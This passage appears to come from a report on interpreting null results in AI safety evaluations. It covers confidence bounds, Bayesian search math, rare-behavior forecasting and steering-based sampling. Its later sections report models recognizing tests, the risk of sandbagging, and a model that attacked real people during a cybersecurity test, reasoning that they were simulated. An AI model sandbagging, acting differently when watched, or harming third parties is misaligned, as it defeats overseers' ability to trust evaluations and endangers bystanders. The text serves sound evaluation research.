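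Evaluators also need a rule for when to stop trying to elicit a behavior. Goemans and colleagues advise them to keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning on a practice set until they see no spurious failures and further work brings little gain. But "little gain" is a matter of judgment, and a developer hoping for a negative result has a reason to stop early. Evaluators could instead set the rule in advance, such as stopping after three consecutive rounds that each raise the score by less than one point, or when the budget runs out.

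A long search can also produce false successes. If an evaluator tries 20 useless prompts and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The evaluator should therefore check the best prompt on questions that weren't used in the search. Wallace and colleagues took this precaution in cybersecurity, using one set of puzzles to decide when to stop training and saving the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

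Goemans and colleagues recommend an independent review of the search, including the records of individual runs, but outside reviewers don't always get that much access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, though the reviewers say it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a report can judge the developer's reasoning, but they can't check whether a better search would have found something.

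### What 3,000 clean samples allow

Suppose an evaluator collects 3,000 answers from a filtered model under ordinary prompts and the behavior never appears. If the model's true rate is p, the chance of getting 3,000 clean answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

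The bound is therefore about 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no instances of the behavior.

A rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000 occurrences in a million uses, and this test can't distinguish that rate from zero. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need about 3 million samples without an occurrence. Even at that rate, there would be a 63% chance of at least one occurrence in a million uses.

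The calculation assumes that the grader catches every occurrence. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and that later users will send similar prompts. If the evaluator collected the 3,000 answers by sampling 100 for each of 30 prompts, the test covers only 30 prompts. The same formula with 30 in place of 3,000 gives a bound of 9.5%, so almost one prompt in ten could reliably bring out the behavior.

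*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a few samples can miss. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

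Small changes in wording also mattered. Another model, Phi-4, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". Nobody had designed the new wording to get past the model's safeguards. A bound calculated from one set of prompts can therefore be far too low for a similar-looking set.

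### How a failed search changes the odds

A deliberate search calls for a different calculation. Suppose that before the search, the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the filtered model has the behavior. The search finds the behavior in 90% of models that have it and never reports it in a model that lacks it. This second condition, no false alarms, means that a model without the behavior always gives a null result. After a null result:

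Chance that the behavior is present = (0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 4%

If the search finds the behavior only half the time, 0.50 replaces 0.10 and the answer is about 18%. The table also covers the case where the evaluator runs several weak searches.

| Search | Chance of missing the behavior | Chance it is present after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% |
| One that finds it half the time | 50% | 18% |
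| Two of these, with independent misses | 25% | 10% |
| Three of these, with independent misses | 12.5% | 5% |
| One that finds it 90% of the time | 10% | 4% |

Three weak searches are almost as good as one strong search, but only if they miss the behavior for different reasons. If a model fails because it doesn't understand the quiz format, it will also fail a hundred rewordings of the same quiz, and the chance stays near 18%. An evaluator would do better to combine methods that work differently, such as asking for written answers, fine-tuning on separate facts and using a probe trained on other subjects.

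Evaluators have to estimate the search's 90% success rate from positive controls, and they will rarely have many of them. If a search succeeds on nine of ten controls, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 55%, and a null result would then leave a 16% chance that the behavior is present. Controls that are easier than the real case would also make the search look better than it is.

The assumption of no false alarms is doubtful for fine-tuning, which may teach a model the behavior. If the 90% search also gave a false alarm for one in five models that lacked the behavior, the chance that a model had the behavior despite a null result would be 5% instead of 4%. False alarms therefore make little difference to a null result here, but they make a positive result much less convincing.

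The 30% starting estimate is a judgment, and evaluators may disagree about it. A null result from the stronger search would lower a starting estimate of 60% to 13%. Evaluators should report how often their search succeeds on controls so that readers can redo the calculation with their own starting estimates.

### Forecasting behaviors too rare to see

Developers can't collect a billion samples before a release, so some researchers try to predict rare behaviors from smaller tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the behavior. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts to estimate how much riskier the worst prompt in a larger set would be.

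They found a fairly regular pattern, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces the behavior with probability 0.1%, or 10⁻³, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 1%, or 10⁻². The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 1.33 and then 0.89. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 5%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

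Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions.

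Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed for each prompt. They steer a copy of the model toward harmful answers, sample from the copy, and correct for the steering by giving each harmful answer a weight:

Weight = probability of the answer in the original model ÷ its probability in the steered copy

If steering makes a harmful answer 1,000 times more likely, that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

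In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, though only in small models and for single output tokens. They break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance combine to give a one-in-a-billion chance. They report that older methods, which search for inputs that trigger the event, often find none and estimate its probability as exactly zero, even though it does sometimes happen. Another method tends to overestimate the probability, which they think may suit safety audits better.

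These methods help show that a behavior is rare in ordinary use, but they help much less in showing that a model cannot produce it. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. A determined user will adapt, and may also fine-tune the model. Angell and colleagues' approach depends on finding a direction that makes the behavior more common, which may not be possible in a filtered model.

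A very low rate of correct answers is also hard to interpret. A language model normally gives every text some tiny probability, including a correct answer it never learned, so "cannot" can't mean a probability of exactly zero. The evaluator could compare the filtered model with one that certainly never saw the subject. If both give the right answer equally rarely, chance is enough to explain the filtered model's correct answers.

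### When a model recognizes the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, as hypothetical and thought that models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Recognizing a test is a first step toward sandbagging, and models now commonly do this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

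A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behavior, but if it does, the test results could be much weaker evidence. Suppose a model shows no bad behavior in 3,000 samples, but in 96% of them it considers that it may be in a test, and it always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 samples are informative about how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper bound on its rate of bad behavior in that case rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%.

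The effect of evaluation awareness is hard to estimate. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for the model's awareness of being tested.

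Some evaluators have limited their conclusions for this reason. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of early tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found no egregious misconduct, but the model remarked so often on possibly being in a test that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by two other Claude models, but wrote that this was not enough to rule it out, citing test recognition and the small number of scenarios.

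A null result is weaker evidence when the model recognizes that it is being tested, but bad behavior still counts against it. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

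For filtered models, the problem is most serious with dispositions. A model that never learned a fact can't reveal it, whether or not it recognizes the test, and fine-tuning on correct answers makes it harder for a model that did learn the fact to hide it. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning as evidence against sandbagging, though they note that it can fail if the demonstrations don't suit the model. With a disposition, however, the evaluator wants to know what the model does by default, and fine-tuning may change that.

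Comparing a filtered model with its matched unfiltered version partly corrects for the effect of test recognition on behavior, if both models recognize tests equally often. But a filter that removes text about AI, like the one Tice and colleagues used, might also make a model worse at recognizing tests. The unfiltered model could then behave better only because it recognized the test, which would make the filter look less effective than it is. Evaluators should therefore measure how often each model recognizes the test as well as how it behaves.

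### Wording the result

The wording of a negative claim should match the search behind it. The example wordings in the table assume that the evaluator also reports the exact behavior tested and how often the search succeeded on positive controls.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| No occurrences in 3,000 ordinary samples | "The model did not do this under ordinary prompts. With 95% confidence, its rate on prompts like these is below 0.1%." |
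| No occurrences in a wide search for prompts that did succeed on the unfiltered model | "We could not prompt the model to do this with methods that work on the unfiltered model." |
| Fine-tuning on some facts did not bring out others, though it did in controls that had learned only a little | "We found no sign that the model had learned these facts." |
| The model stayed below a set threshold after fine-tuning on the removed material | "The model could not do this within this budget, using these data and methods." |
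| The model reached the threshold during that fine-tuning | "The model can do this after this much further training." |

The third wording describes what the model had learned, while the fourth describes what someone could make it do. A developer releasing a model for download needs evidence for the fourth, gathered with a budget that matches that of the attackers it is worried about. If another team later succeeds with ten times that budget, the original statement will still be true, but a plain "cannot" would have been wrong.
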